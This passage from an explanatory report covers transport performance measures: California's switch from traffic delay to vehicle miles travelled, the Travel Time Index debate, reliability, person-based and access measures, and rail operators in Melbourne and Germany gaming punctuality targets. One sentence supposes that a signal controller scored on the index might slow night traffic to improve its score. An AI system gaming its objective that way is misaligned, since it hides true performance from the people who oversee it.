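| Slightly higher | 40% |
| About the same | 18% |
| Slightly lower | 6% |
| Much lower | 9% |

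These are officials' impressions, and developers might describe the effects differently. Denser places were more likely to report savings. Of the respondents, 42 per cent expected fewer projects than before to have a significant transport impact, and 43 per cent expected more. In many places the burden had moved towards low-density areas far from transit, as the law intended.

LOS matters less than it did, even where it is still used. Delay alone no longer counts as environmental harm, so neighbours who oppose a block of flats cannot base a CEQA lawsuit on a failing junction. *SB 743 Implementation by Local Governments for Land Use Projects*, a study from the University of California, Davis, found that every local government it covered still used LOS outside CEQA, but these analyses were not necessarily as thorough or expensive as the old ones. The officials and consultants interviewed agreed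 that the change could speed up development in cities.

The best evidence on where homes get built comes from *Environmental Policies from Ambition to Action*, a doctoral dissertation at the same university (Hosseinzade, 2025). Hosseinzade compared the residential projects that San Jose permitted before and after the change and found a shift towards areas where people drive less, as the law intended. But San Jose was already trying to steer growth towards transit, and a before-and-after comparison of one city cannot fully separate the effect of the new measure from the effects of the city's other policies or other changes in its housing market around 2020. The comparison also covers only where developers got permission to build, so it doesn't show whether anyone drove less.

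### Thresholds to suit the place

Local governments can choose their own thresholds if they have evidence to support them. The state allowed this partly because of what a City of Los Altos report calls an "urban-rural divide". A strict threshold could have required a full environmental impact report for almost every development in places where homes are far apart.

The *City Decisions Checklist* (2021) from SBCTA, the transport authority for San Bernardino County, offers cities four thresholds: 15 per cent below existing VMT, 14.3 per cent below existing VMT, below what the city's long-term plan would produce, or any amount below existing VMT. The third option lets a city that has planned for a great deal of driving judge new projects against that plan. The case for relying on local plans, according to Fehr & Peers, is that they express a community's own priorities for growth. In 2022 a court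 accepted that a county may use a different threshold from another agency's if it discloses and explains the disagreement.

The area chosen for comparison matters as much as the percentage. If the county compared the forty edge-of-town houses only with its outer suburbs, where residents might average 26 miles a day, the threshold would be 22.1 miles and the houses would pass. The Governor's Office of Land Use and Climate Innovation warns against such comparisons because they can leave out the areas where people drive least, but its advice isn't binding.

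Hosseinzade also surveyed 133 cities and counties to find out what led them to adopt thresholds and how strict these were. Local political ideology, population and technical capacity all mattered. Where the planning staff included environmental advocates, the odds of adopting a threshold were more than 30 times higher. An estimate that large from 133 replies is probably imprecise, but it suggests that a few employees can make a difference. Places that already had low VMT were more likely to choose strict thresholds. The Davis study found that most governments that had adopted thresholds stayed close to the state's recommendations. Fehr & Peers, writing later, report that some now depart from them substantially.

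San Diego County tested the limits of this freedom in 2022, when it adopted a guide with two screening rules that two environmental groups challenged in court. The county had already scrapped one VMT proposal after objections from the building industry, according to *Judge Overturns San Diego County's Transportation Guidelines* (Raftery, 2025). One of the challenged rules was the state's rule for projects with fewer than 110 trips. The other excused development in "infill village areas". The county identified these areas by the density of housing and street junctions and by access to jobs, then extended them to match village boundaries.

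The county never checked how much people in the villages drove. CEQA Developments' *Fourth District Invalidates San Diego County's Infill and Small Project VMT Screening* (2025) explains that the little evidence available suggested they drove more than the county average. The county argued that planners generally accept that infill does not significantly increase driving, and that its small-project rule came from the state. An appeal court rejected both arguments in March 2025. The county had to show that the impact in these areas would normally be insignificant, even if infill might well be better than building elsewhere. It also needed some local evidence for the 110 trips, a burden the court called "not an onerous one".

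The county had in effect used infill as a proxy for low VMT without checking that infill projects produce less driving. VMT is itself a proxy for environmental harm. The ruling makes this shortcut harder, but it also adds work for small builders, whom the state had hoped to spare. The state's current guidance on mitigation payments assumes 6.21 trips a day for a market-rate home, according to Snell & Wilmer's *California Issues Final Guidance for AB 130's Statewide VMT Mitigation Program* (2026). At that rate, the small-project rule would have let through up to seventeen homes on any site, however remote.

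California's Supreme Court declined to review the case, and the county removed both rules in January 2026. The immediate disruption seems to have been limited. The County of San Diego's *Minute Order No. 6* (2026) records that most pending projects were consistent with the county's general plan and could use a different exemption, with no VMT mitigation.

### Who makes the forecast and who checks it

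As with LOS, developers gain from a favourable forecast. The worked examples in the *AB 130 Statewide Vehicle Miles Traveled (VMT) Mitigation Program Guidance* (Governor's Office of Land Use and Climate Innovation, 2026) label the project's VMT "provided by applicant". One example is a development of 100 homes in Milpitas, near San Jose, with 3.06 residents per home. The forecast is 13.74 miles per resident a day and the threshold is 11.33, so the excess is 2.41 miles per resident, or 738 miles a day in total. At the local price of $4,891 per daily mile, the developer would pay about $3.6 million, or $36,000 a home. If the forecast were half a mile per resident lower, a difference of less than 4 per cent, the payment would fall by about $750,000.

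The city or county still decides how much mitigation to require and can question the forecast. But it needs a good model to do so, and Fehr & Peers say many cities and counties lack one that gives reasonable figures and responds properly to changes in land use. Some use commercial services such as Replica, which estimates travel from phone-location data. Their proprietary methods can make these services harder to scrutinise. The state chose Replica for its own calculations, explaining that regional models use inconsistent methods and do not cover all of California.

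Forecasts of mitigation's effect can err in the same direction. If a developer gives residents free transit passes, some will stop driving, but other drivers may fill the road space they leave. Fehr & Peers note that the handbook many analysts use to estimate how much transit passes reduce driving ignores this effect.

The Davis researchers found that most local governments gave little attention to monitoring VMT after construction. VMT is harder to check than delay, which an engineer can time at the junction. A counter on a driveway records how many cars leave but not how far they go, so the city would need a travel survey or location data. Without a check, a model that consistently underestimates driving on the edge of town can go uncorrected.

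The state does track total driving. Caltrans quotes the Air Resources Board's 2022 plan, which said California was "not on track" to achieve the reduction in driving called for in 2017. This is weak evidence about the effect of SB 743 alone, because the law affects new projects and most Californians live in homes built before it.

### Paying for miles saved elsewhere

Developers can usually pass the VMT test by building near a railway station, but passing is harder in a town with few buses. *CEQA Transportation Mitigation Fees and Other Key Reforms*, from the law firm Coblentz, says the measure has been especially difficult for projects outside transit-rich urban areas. In Hanford, a Central Valley city, the city's own assessment found that a plan for 615 detached houses would have a "significant and unavoidable" VMT impact. Santa Monica Next's *Winners and Losers in California's VMT-Based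 CEQA System*, which is openly critical of the policy, argues that such findings make badly needed homes slower and more expensive to build. The state replies that a city can still approve such a project if it finds that the benefits outweigh the harm, and that every region has low-VMT areas where building has become easier. The extra analysis and mitigation still add costs.

A 2025 law, Assembly Bill 130 (AB 130), created another option. A developer can pay into a state fund that helps finance affordable housing, where residents tend to drive less, and count the difference against the project's own VMT. The state published the method on 30 June 2026:

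price per daily mile = 1.03 × (subsidy needed per affordable home ÷ daily miles saved per affordable home)

The subsidy is 15 per cent of the average cost of building an affordable home. To find the miles saved, the state assumes 4.81 car trips a day for an affordable home and 6.21 for a market-rate one, and multiplies each by the region's average trip length. For the main Southern California region, Snell & Wilmer report a subsidy of $102,300 and a saving of 14.5 miles a day. With the extra 3 per cent for administration, the price is $7,267 per daily mile. At that price, the forty edge-of-town houses would owe about $3.6 million, or $91,000 each. Nossaman's *CEQA Reform is Here* warns that AB 130 does not prevent mitigation from raising housing costs, particularly in lower-income markets.

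The fund pays about 15 per cent of the cost of an affordable home and takes credit for the whole reduction in driving. That is reasonable only if the home would not have been built otherwise, and applicants do have to show that their projects are infeasible without the money.

Critics of the draft guidance objected to the baseline. The state compares residents of the new affordable home with the people who would have lived in a market-rate home on the same site. The critics wanted to compare them with low-income residents elsewhere in the region, because they thought the programme mainly moves such households to better locations. The state answered that other people will move into the homes these households leave, and that the law directs it to credit the building of new affordable housing. The first argument also raises a problem for the state's own method, because the better-off household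 that would have lived on the site will presumably live somewhere else and drive there, perhaps farther. Driving in the region may therefore not fall by the full amount credited.

Lawyers also disagree about how voluntary the payments will remain. The state calls them "purely optional", and CEQA Developments' *AB 130's Statewide VMT Mitigation Program* (2026) notes that developers can use the programme only if the local government opts in. The programme is limited at first to projects with public funding. Snell & Wilmer expect that once it opens to private projects, developers will have to pay or prove that they can't afford to, because CEQA requires all feasible mitigation. Fehr & Peers point to a 2024 trial court decision that required San Bernardino County to give evidence for rejecting a mitigation measure. A city that stays out of the programme may also have to give evidence for its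 decision.

The law requires the state to evaluate the funded housing, including its effect on VMT, starting the year after it first distributes money. Most developments get less follow-up. The Governor's Office of Land Use and Climate Innovation's *New Assembly Bill (AB) 130 Statewide Vehicle Miles Traveled (VMT) Mitigation Program* (2026) announced that the state also plans to turn the guidance into formal regulations. The state must update the guidance at least every three years.

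### The harder case of new roads

SB 743 is less strict for road projects than for housing. An agency that adds road capacity can choose how to measure the project's transport impact, although the Governor's Office of Planning and Research advises it to report any extra driving whichever measure it chooses. Caltrans adopted VMT for state highways in 2020, but other agencies may still judge a new lane by the delay it removes.

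Those that do estimate induced demand can easily underestimate it. Regional planners typically start with a map of where homes and jobs will be in, say, twenty years, then run a traffic model with and without the new road. Because the homes are in the same places in both runs, the model can show existing residents taking longer trips, but not new subdivisions that developers build because the road makes the sites convenient. The Governor's Office of Planning and Research acknowledged this weakness in 2018 and said that regional plans would have to include the effects of roads on land use to capture induced travel fully.

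Researchers at Davis offer an alternative, a calculator that estimates the extra driving from an area's lane miles and how much people already drive there. Caltrans' *SB 743 Implementation Resources* lists it alongside an expert panel's report on forecasting induced travel. The calculator now gives a range of 20 per cent either side of its estimate, which matters more once each mile has a price. In the state's example, a road project in Milpitas induces a million miles of driving a year, and the payment is $13 million. An error of up to 20 per cent would put the payment anywhere from $10.4 million to $15.6 million. Here too the applicant supplies the forecast. When a transport department leads the environmental review for its own highway, it also judges whether the forecast is sound, though opponents can challenge the result in court.

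Road projects generally need no such estimate if the state assumes they will not increase driving substantially. These include ramp meters, retimed signals and short extra lanes added for safety. The assumption is probably right for one retimed junction. It is less certain for a control system that makes a whole network noticeably faster, because drivers respond to quicker journeys whether they result from new lanes or from software.

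An agency can soundly estimate that a highway will increase driving and still build it after finding that its benefits outweigh the harm. Governor Gavin Newsom has since signed SB 1087, a bill aimed at the funding for such projects. Newton (2026) reported in October, in *Newsom Signs Bill to Better Align California Transportation Spending With Climate Goals*, that the bill ties transport investment more closely to regional climate plans.

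## Baselines and units: free flow, reliability, people and access

California stopped counting drivers' delay in environmental reviews, but most congestion statistics are still based on it. Those statistics depend on the baseline journey that analysts compare slower ones with, and on the unit, which may be a vehicle, a commuter, a mile or a resident. Changing either can reverse the ranking of two cities, even if the journeys themselves stay the same.

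### The Travel Time Index

The best-known US congestion figures come from the Urban Mobility Report, published by the Texas A&M Transportation Institute. One of its main measures is a ratio:

Travel Time Index = travel time in the peak period ÷ travel time at free-flow speed

Schrank, Albert and colleagues (2025), in *2025 Urban Mobility Report*, estimate that the ratio of rush-hour to free-flow travel time averaged 1.26 across 494 US urban areas in 2024, up from 1.10 in 1982. A trip that takes 20 minutes on a clear road would therefore take about 25 in the rush hour.

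Suppose the typical commute in a compact city takes 20 minutes on clear roads and 24 at the peak, which gives an index of 1.2. In a spread-out city, the typical commute takes 40 minutes on clear roads and 44 at the peak, which gives 1.1. Drivers lose four minutes in both cities, but the spread-out city gets the better score even though its residents spend 20 minutes longer on each trip. The index equals 1 + (delay ÷ free-flow time), so for any given delay, a longer free-flow time produces a lower index.

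The index can improve without any rush-hour journey getting faster. If night traffic in the compact city slowed so that the clear-road trip took 22 minutes, the index would fall from 1.2 to 1.09, while the peak trip would still take 24 minutes. A signal controller with the index as its objective might slow night traffic to lower the index, though an agency is unlikely to do so.

### The dispute over Charlotte and Chicago

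Joe Cortright, an economist in Portland, Oregon, made this objection in *Driven Apart* (2010), using the institute's own figures for 2007. He wrote the critique for CEOs for Cities, an organisation of urban leaders.

| Average peak-period travel per day | Charlotte | Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 19.0 miles | 13.5 miles |
| Time without congestion | 38.4 minutes | 22.8 minutes |
| Delay | 9.6 minutes | 9.8 minutes |
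| Total time | 48.0 minutes | 32.6 minutes |
| Travel Time Index | 1.25 | 1.43 |

Chicago had the second-worst index in the country and Charlotte's was about average, yet travellers in Charlotte spent 15 minutes longer on the road each day than those in Chicago.

Portland's travel time index rose from 1.07 to 1.29 between 1982 and 2007, while Cortright calculates that average peak travel fell from 54 minutes a day to 43 because people were making shorter trips. Those figures imply that daily delay rose from about 3.5 minutes to nearly 10, so traffic got worse even though people were getting home sooner.

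Cortright also disputed the data. The institute had estimated speeds from traffic counts, using a curve that its researchers fitted partly by eye. Speeds recorded by the traffic-data company INRIX gave a lower index for almost every metropolitan area. The institute then switched to INRIX speeds. The *2011 Urban Mobility Report* (Schrank, Lomax and Eisele, 2011) gives Chicago an index of 1.24 for 2010, though the recession had also reduced traffic.

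The new data weakened Cortright's example as well. The 2011 edition gives 71 hours of delay a year for each car commuter in Chicago and 25 in Charlotte, so the delays no longer look equal. Some of that gap may come from the unit, because the institute divided delay at all hours by the number of people who commute by car, and about 40 per cent of delay nationally fell outside the peak. A city where many people take the train to work has fewer car commuters to divide by, which raises its figure. The algebra behind Cortright's objection still holds, whatever the figures for these two cities.

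The 2011 edition also introduced total travel time, the sum of delay and free-flow time, which was close to what Cortright wanted. The measure's first results ranked Jackson, Mississippi, second worst in the country and Baltimore 67th, and the researchers warned that the data needed work. They also objected to using it to show that people choose their homes badly, since families often accept a long commute for good schools or a larger house. That is a fair defence of the families, but it doesn't justify leaving the length of their drive out of the score.

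Tim Lomax of the institute debated Cortright in Madison, Wisconsin, in 2011. According to *that influential texas "urban mobility report"*, a post by the transit planner Jarrett Walker on the blog Human Transit, Lomax replied that the institute now put less emphasis on the index, and showed a table of how rarely recent editions of the report mentioned it. Walker thought the real problem was the report's title, and would not have objected to an "Urban Congestion Report".

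Reason Foundation's *Texas Transportation Institute Knows how to Measure Congestion* defended the index by citing average one-way commutes of 25.2 minutes in Charlotte and 31.0 in Chicago, which reverses Cortright's ranking of the two cities. Reason, a think tank that favours toll lanes, does not say whether those averages include train and bus commuters, which would matter in Chicago. But the discrepancy is a good reason to treat Cortright's minutes as estimates.

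Ten years later, Lasley, Lomax and colleagues (2021) at the Texas A&M Transportation Institute conceded in *The Keys to Estimating Mobility in Urban Areas* that the index has a "major weakness", which is that it favours raising speeds over reducing total travel time. They compare a suburban commuter who drives 20 miles in 24 minutes with an urban commuter who travels 2 miles in 10 minutes. Three of the four measures that agencies typically use favour the suburban trip, though the urban commuter spends 14 fewer minutes travelling. The institute still publishes the index alongside other measures and tells readers that there is "no single, best measure".

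### Choosing a normal speed

Analysts usually measure free-flow speed from traffic between about 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. The speed limit is an alternative, and the choice can decide whether a road looks congested. If traffic moves at 65 mph overnight and 50 mph at the peak, and the limit is 55, the index is 1.30 against the overnight speed and 1.10 against the limit. If the authorities cut the limit to 45 and nobody slowed down, the second index would fall to 0.90, and drivers would appear to have negative delay. Lasley and colleagues recommend free-flow speed for this reason, though they warn that traffic signals distort it on city streets even at night. Lomax's *Refining the Real-Timed Urban Mobility Report* records that the institute has changed its definition for those streets.

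Critics usually object to free flow as a baseline because no city could provide it at eight in the morning. Building enough road space for everyone to drive at overnight speeds would probably cost far more than the time saved would be worth. Litman (2012), in *Toward Comprehensive and Multi-Modal Performance Evaluation*, complains that the institute in effect expects level of service A everywhere, when most economists consider C or D better for a city's rush hour. He lowers the estimated cost of congestion in 2010 from $327 per resident to about $110, partly by changing the baseline and partly by valuing drivers' time less. The institute's national estimate for 2024 is $269 billion. Its consistent baseline makes that figure useful for following trends, but fixing the roads could not recover the full amount.

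While the federal government was drafting its own measures, state highway officials proposed letting states and regional planning bodies set the benchmark speed themselves. SSTI's *As federal government mulls performance measures, the TTI congestion report returns* (2015) describes this as an improvement on free flow. The proposal would have allowed for local conditions, but it would also have let agencies choose the standard for judging their own roads.

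### Reliability

A commuter who knows the drive will take 40 minutes can leave 40 minutes before they need to arrive. If it takes 25 minutes on most days and 50 on some, the commuter must either allow 50 minutes every day or sometimes be late. Reliability measures describe this variation using percentiles. In a month with 20 working days, a commuter's trip takes longer than the 80th percentile about once a week and longer than the 95th about once a month.

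The Planning Time Index divides the 95th percentile travel time by the free-flow time. Schrank and colleagues report that it rose from 1.62 to 1.70 on US urban freeways between 2019 and 2024, so a driver with an urgent trip that takes 20 minutes on a clear road should allow 34 minutes. The Victoria Transport Policy Institute's *Performance Evaluation* defines the buffer index as the gap between the 95th percentile and the average, divided by the average. The main federal measure divides the 80th percentile by the median, the time that half of journeys exceed.

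These baselines can give opposite verdicts, as three invented roads show. Each takes 20 minutes to drive when clear.

| Road | Median | 80th percentile | 95th percentile | 80th percentile ÷ median | 95th percentile ÷ free flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 22 minutes | 25 minutes | 30 minutes | 1.14 | 1.5 |
| Erratic | 22 minutes | 35 minutes | 50 minutes | 1.59 | 2.5 |
| Jammed every day | 44 minutes | 48 minutes | 52 minutes | 1.09 | 2.6 |

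The jammed road scores best against the median and worst against free flow. Both scores are correct, because the first measures how much the journey time varies and the second measures how much time a cautious driver needs. An agency that used only the median would have little reason to reduce the daily jam.

### The federal measures since MAP-21

In 2012 Congress passed a transport law, MAP-21, that required national performance measures for highways. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) proposed a set in 2016. Some commenters, including engineers, objected that the proposal concentrated on people driving alone. In its final rule (Federal Register, 2017), the agency removed a measure of peak-hour travel times and another of truck congestion. It also counted excessive delay only during peak hours, rather than throughout the day as in the draft.

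| Current federal measure | How agencies calculate it | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of Interstates, and of other main highways | A stretch is reliable if the 80th percentile is less than 1.50 times the median in each daytime period | Share of person-miles on reliable stretches |
| Truck reliability on Interstates | 95th percentile ÷ median | Ratio, averaged by length of road |
| Peak-hour excessive delay | Time beyond the threshold journey | Hours per resident per year |
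| Travel other than driving alone | Share of travel by carpool, transit, walking and other means | Percentage |

The reliability limit has the same weakness as a letter grade. A stretch with a ratio of 1.49 counts in full and one at 1.51 doesn't count at all, so an agency can improve its percentage most cheaply by working on roads just over the limit. The percentage could also improve because ordinary days got slower. If the median on the erratic road rose from 22 minutes to 24 and its bad days stayed the same, the ratio would fall from 1.59 to 1.46, and the road would count as reliable.

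The delay measure depends partly on speed limits, because its threshold usually falls with them. If a state lowered a limit from 60 to 50 mph, the threshold would fall from 36 to 30 mph, and cars moving at 30 mph would go from 20 seconds of excessive delay per mile to none. The state might have good safety reasons for the change, but its congestion figure would improve even if traffic moved no faster.

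The measure covers only peak hours, which made more sense in 2017 than it does now. Schrank and colleagues find that midday and weekend slowdowns account for a larger share of delay than before the pandemic, partly because people with hybrid jobs travel at different times. A region could meet its federal target even as congestion spreads into the rest of the day.

The congestion and reliability measures have outlasted a federal attempt to add a climate measure. In 2025, FHWA's *National Performance Management Measures; Assessing Performance of the National Highway System* repealed the requirement for states to set declining carbon dioxide targets. In a separate rule, FHWA (2025) deleted expired provisions, including a population threshold of one million that had applied to the delay measure only at the start. The rest of the programme was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in August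 2026.

### Counting vehicles or people

Suppose a bus with fifty passengers waits at a signal while fifty cars, each with only a driver, approach on the other road. An early green for the bus would save it 40 seconds and delay each car by 10. A controller that minimizes total vehicle delay will keep the bus waiting, because the early green saves 40 seconds and adds 500. If it minimizes the total delay to people instead, it will let the bus through, because the passengers save 2,000 seconds between them and the drivers lose 500. With these timings, 13 passengers are enough to justify the early green.

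The controller needs a count or an estimate of the people on board each vehicle. If it uses an average, it will give an almost empty bus the same priority as a full one. Many published statistics avoid the problem by counting vehicles. For example, the averages in FHWA's *Operations Performance Measurement Program* weight each road by the vehicle miles driven on it.

Planners in Minneapolis–St Paul ran short of money to widen congested roads and moved towards person throughput, the number of people who pass a point in a given time. A busy freeway lane might carry 1,800 cars an hour, or about 2,000 people at 1.1 per car. Forty buses an hour with fifty passengers each would add only 40 to vehicle throughput but would carry another 2,000 people. If the buses can use the hard shoulder, the region gets the equivalent of another lane without building one.

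Lasley and colleagues describe a similar effect for a carpool lane. Suppose 2,700 vehicles carry 3,000 people in the ordinary lanes, where the Travel Time Index is 1.5, while 600 vehicles carry 2,000 people in a free-flowing carpool lane. The average index is 1.41 by vehicle and 1.30 by person. A region with a target of 1.35 would meet it only if it counted people. But most drivers in the ordinary lanes would notice no improvement. Person throughput, like any other measure of flow, also doesn't measure journey times.

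Delay per person also depends on which people are counted. Litman notes that car commuters in Washington, D.C., lost 74 hours each in 2010, compared with 57 in Houston. But only 43 per cent of Washington's commuters drove, against 88 per cent in Houston. Averaged over all commuters, the loss was 32 hours in Washington and 50 in Houston, which reverses the ranking. This calculation assumes that train and bus passengers had no delay, so it somewhat understates Washington's loss. The institute's 2011 edition explains that tourists inflate the figures for delay per commuter in Orlando and Las Vegas, because they add to the delay but not to the number of local commuters.

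No average shows how delay is distributed among travellers. CMAP's *Measuring and mitigating traffic congestion part 1*, from Chicago's regional planning agency, points out that some travellers face severe congestion and others almost none, and that only some travellers can change where, when or how they travel.

### Access to destinations

People mostly travel to get somewhere, and a short slow trip may serve them as well as a long fast one. Accessibility measures this directly by counting the destinations someone can reach within a given time. For jobs and a 30-minute limit:

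accessibility of a home = total jobs in all the places its residents can reach within 30 minutes

Drivers in a city with slower traffic can have more jobs within reach. Suppose two cities both have evenly spread jobs and straight roads in every direction. In the spread-out city, drivers average 40 mph, so in 30 minutes they can reach anywhere within 20 miles, an area of about 1,257 square miles. At 400 jobs per square mile, that area contains about 503,000 jobs. In the compact city, drivers average 15 mph and can reach only about 177 square miles in the same time, but at 4,000 jobs per square mile, that area contains about 707,000 jobs.

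Accessibility therefore avoids the fault that Cortright found in the Travel Time Index. Accessibility improves when a road gets faster, and also when a new home is built close to existing jobs. The forty central flats that did badly under level of service would raise the region's average accessibility, provided the extra traffic didn't slow everyone else too much. Analysts can also calculate accessibility separately for people with and without cars, which shows differences that a measure of road speed leaves out.

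Access is harder to calculate than delay. The National Academies' *A Review of Current Practice, Data, and Metrics* (2025) explains that the simplest version counts destinations within a straight-line distance, which ignores rivers, congestion and missing bus routes. A better measure uses travel times over the whole network, usually from a regional traffic model or mobile phone movements. When agencies study whether disadvantaged areas get a fair share of investment, they more often just map where the projects are. This takes little expertise, but it doesn't show whether a new station takes people nearby to suitable jobs. The review suggests that agencies may prefer simple measures because the better ones need more computing.

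Whoever measures access also has to choose the time limit, the kinds of destination and the means of travel. Limits of 30 to 60 minutes are common for jobs, and a 30-minute limit excludes a job 31 minutes away. A bus that arrives two minutes sooner could therefore add thousands of jobs to one neighbourhood's score and none to the next. Responsibility for the score is also hard to assign, because a state transport department can retime signals but usually can't decide where a city allows homes.

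Lasley and colleagues raise a different objection, that most accessibility measures count the places people could go but don't show where they do go. Schrank and colleagues try to fix this with "observed access", which is based on actual car trips. One of their measures, coverage, is the average share of an urban area that trips from a given starting point reach within 30 minutes. In 2024 it was 25.3 per cent in Denver and 3.8 per cent in New York. But New York's urban area is more than five times as large, so the percentages work out at about 166 square miles in Denver and 131 in New York. Coverage also counts land rather than jobs or shops, and a square mile of New York generally contains many more of both.

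The new measures are called "policy neutral" because a city might want coverage to rise, so that people reach more places, or to fall, because what they need is nearby. Coverage is therefore useful for describing a city, but it can't serve as an objective until someone decides whether it should rise or fall. The data include only car trips, and observed trips don't show whether a resident stays close to home by choice or has no way of going farther.

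## How train and bus operators met targets at passengers' expense

A government that pays a company to run trains or buses usually states in the contract what it will measure and how much a good result is worth. If the company improves a measured figure at its passengers' expense, auditors and journalists can compare its behaviour with the contract. Road agencies seldom leave such clear evidence, because no single company drives all the cars. The evidence that operators did this is fairly good for Melbourne's trains and Santiago's buses, but more disputed for Germany's long-distance trains.

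### Melbourne's skipped stations

Metro Trains Melbourne has run the city's suburban trains since 2009 under a contract with the state of Victoria. According to the Victorian Auditor-General's Office's *Managing the Performance of Rail Franchisees* (2016), the state agency in charge, Public Transport Victoria, judged the company by the percentage of trains that arrived no more than one minute early or 4 minutes 59 seconds late, and published the figure. Until March 2015 the company's own staff recorded the arrival times on paper, and only at the train's destination. A train could be late at every earlier stop and still count as on time if it made up the delay before the last station.

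Bonuses and penalties depended on a different figure, passenger-weighted minutes of delay, which the agency did not publish. It combined the length of each delay with the number of people affected, and gave extra weight to peak times. If one train with 100 passengers and another with 1,000 both arrived six minutes late, the public figure counted two late trains, while the bonus calculation gave the second ten times as much weight. The bonus calculation also left out events beyond the company's control, such as extreme storms, which the public figure included. The company could therefore beat the published standard and still pay a penalty without newspaper readers being able to tell.

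The bonus figure was closer to what passengers care about, but it relied on the same arrival records. According to the Auditor-General, an operator might skip stations to recover time after a disruption and so avoid the penalty for reaching the destination late. Suppose a train is running six minutes late and gains two minutes by skipping four stations. The 440 passengers who stay on board save 880 minutes between them. Another 60 people wanted to get on or off at the skipped stations, and if each loses 15 minutes, they lose 900. Passengers lose 20 minutes overall, but the train arrives four minutes late and counts as on time.

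Public Transport Victoria knew that a company recording its own lateness might make mistakes in its own favour, so it sent surveyors to check. They found that the company had under-reported late trains between 2011–12 and 2014–15, and the agency imposed about A$2 million in penalties. The contract capped bonuses and penalties at A$1.1 million a month, so the company could earn more in two months than it was penalised for those four years. After penalties, the company made A$28.6 million from the performance scheme between December 2009 and June 2016.

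The surveyors checked arrivals but did not follow trains along the line, so they missed the skipped stations. In March 2013 the agency asked the company to start reporting them itself. The company could leave out any skip it considered forced, such as one made after a passenger needed medical help. It also reported the causes of its own delays, which affected its bonuses, and the agency relied on it to do so in good faith.

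Some skipping may be justified, because a late train holds up the trains behind it, and people farther down the line may gain more than those on the skipped platforms lose. The state's transport minister, Jacinta Allan, said the previous government had defended the practice, though she was speaking of her political opponents. In May 2015, her government began publishing the number of skips each month. *Victoria to clamp down on station skipping* (Probert, 2015) reported that the first figures showed 97 unplanned express trains among more than 60,000 services. Even if all 97 would otherwise have been late, skipping added less than 0.2 of a percentage point to that month's punctuality. But the practice had already declined by then, and nobody counted skips before 2013.

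An automated system replaced the paper records in March 2015. It timed trains at many more places, but not at every station, which the agency considered too expensive and technically difficult. A survey that June found no significant errors, but the agency had not checked the system again by the end of 2016. The Victorian Auditor-General's Office reports that skipping fell significantly between June 2014 and June 2016. Publication and automation both started during those two years, so it is hard to tell which reduced skipping, or whether the company only reported fewer skips.

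For the next contract, due in late 2017, the agency planned to measure trains at more points so that it could penalise skipping directly. It also wanted higher standards. The old punctuality threshold of 87 per cent was two percentage points below the previous operator's average, and the contract didn't allow the agency to raise it. Metro had been above it since late 2011. *Maintaining Railway Assets Across Metropolitan Melbourne* (Victorian Auditor-General's Office, 2023) reports that Metro met the later target of 92 per cent in only two-thirds of months up to December 2022. It also found that Metro's maintenance plans concentrated on punctuality, reliability and safety and neglected some of the contract's other aims, such as keeping down the cost of obsolete equipment.

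Melbourne had a similar problem because its tram operator, Yarra Trams, ran the system that recorded its own punctuality. The system dated from 1987, checked trams at three to five points on each route and could not locate them exactly. The contracts also paid bonuses for things like cleanliness and clear passenger information. Yarra Trams collected more than A$1 million in these bonuses over three years, even though some of its scores got worse. Inspecting stops and vehicles cost so much that the agency stopped doing it in 2012 and based the bonuses on a telephone survey of passengers.

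### Cancelled trains in Germany

Deutsche Bahn, Germany's state-owned railway, counts a long-distance train as late if it arrives more than six minutes behind schedule, but leaves cancelled trains out of the calculation, according to Logan in *DB accused of cancelling delayed trains to improve punctuality stats*. If 60 of 100 trains arrive on time, punctuality is 60 per cent. If the company cancels ten of the 40 late trains, punctuality rises to 60 out of 90, or 67 per cent, but passengers on the cancelled trains have to find another way to travel.

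The company was under pressure to improve its punctuality figure. Deutsche Bahn's *Punctuality* records that in March 2025 it forecast 65 to 70 per cent for the year, and that it achieved 60.1 per cent. The company's operating rules require staff to put punctuality ahead of everything except safety. The minutes of the Bundestag transport committee's meeting on 24 September, *Kurzprotokoll der 7. Sitzung* (2025), record that the transport minister, Patrick Schnieder, wanted 70 per cent by 2029 and managers' bonuses tied much more closely to punctuality. Luigi Pantisano, an opposition member, asked where the 70 per cent came from and said he would prefer no number to one the minister had simply picked, because such numbers had led to problematic measures in the past.

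The news magazine *Der Spiegel* cited internal memos and staff group chats to allege that the company had cancelled usable trains that same month to improve its statistics. On 11 September the company cancelled a late train when the train reached Cologne. On 16 September it cancelled a train from Munich to Hamburg and blamed a sudden staff shortage, but the chats reportedly gave punctuality as the reason. Staff told the magazine that both trains continued to their destinations without passengers.

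Deutsche Bahn denied that it generally cancels trains for this purpose, but accepted that it sometimes cancels one early when that makes operational sense. It said passengers on the two trains had other ways to travel, and that it also had to limit delays to other trains. In a statement quoted in NPR's *Germany's train service is one of Europe's worst*, it objected that the magazine had relied on dispatchers' chat messages rather than "actual data used for collecting statistics".

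That objection addresses only part of the allegation. The company could compile its statistics correctly and still have cancelled some of the trains for the wrong reason. Its operational explanation is more plausible, because a late train that skips its remaining stops frees up platforms and may reach its next starting point in time. But an empty train still takes up track, so other trains benefit less than if it stopped running. The staff shortage is also possible, since a train can have a driver but lack the attendants it needs to carry passengers. osna.fm's *Train Punctuality* reported that Mario Reiß, who chairs the train drivers' union, called the practice an "open secret", but he offered no figures and the union is often in dispute with the company.

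Cancellations have increased since then. osna.fm's *German Rail's Disruption Crisis*, relaying a report in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, puts full cancellations at 3.4 per cent of long-distance trains between January and May 2026, up from 1.3 per cent a year earlier. A further 4.2 per cent ran only part of the way. A broader internal count, which also included trains running with a section missing, came to nearly 11 per cent, but the company declined to confirm it. For the first half of the year, dpa-AFX's *Deutsche Bahn* (2026) puts whole and partial cancellations at about 8 per cent of long-distance trains. These figures do not show why dispatchers cancelled trains. Germany's railways have worn-out track and extensive construction, which would cause cancellations anyway, and the share of cancelled trains was already rising before the allegations, according to the regulator, Bundesnetzagentur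 (2025).

Leaving out full cancellations at the 2026 rate of 34 per 1,000 trains raises the company's punctuality figure by at most two percentage points, apart from any effect on other trains. If 60 per cent of the remaining 966 trains arrive on time, about 580 are punctual. Had the other 34 all run late, punctuality would have been 58 per cent. The difference would matter to a manager whose bonus depended on reaching 60 per cent, but it is too small to hide how poor punctuality was. Almost half of long-distance trains were late in September 2026, and ntv's *Fast jeder zweite Fernzug im September zu spät* (2026) predicted that the company would miss its goal of at least 60 per cent for the year.

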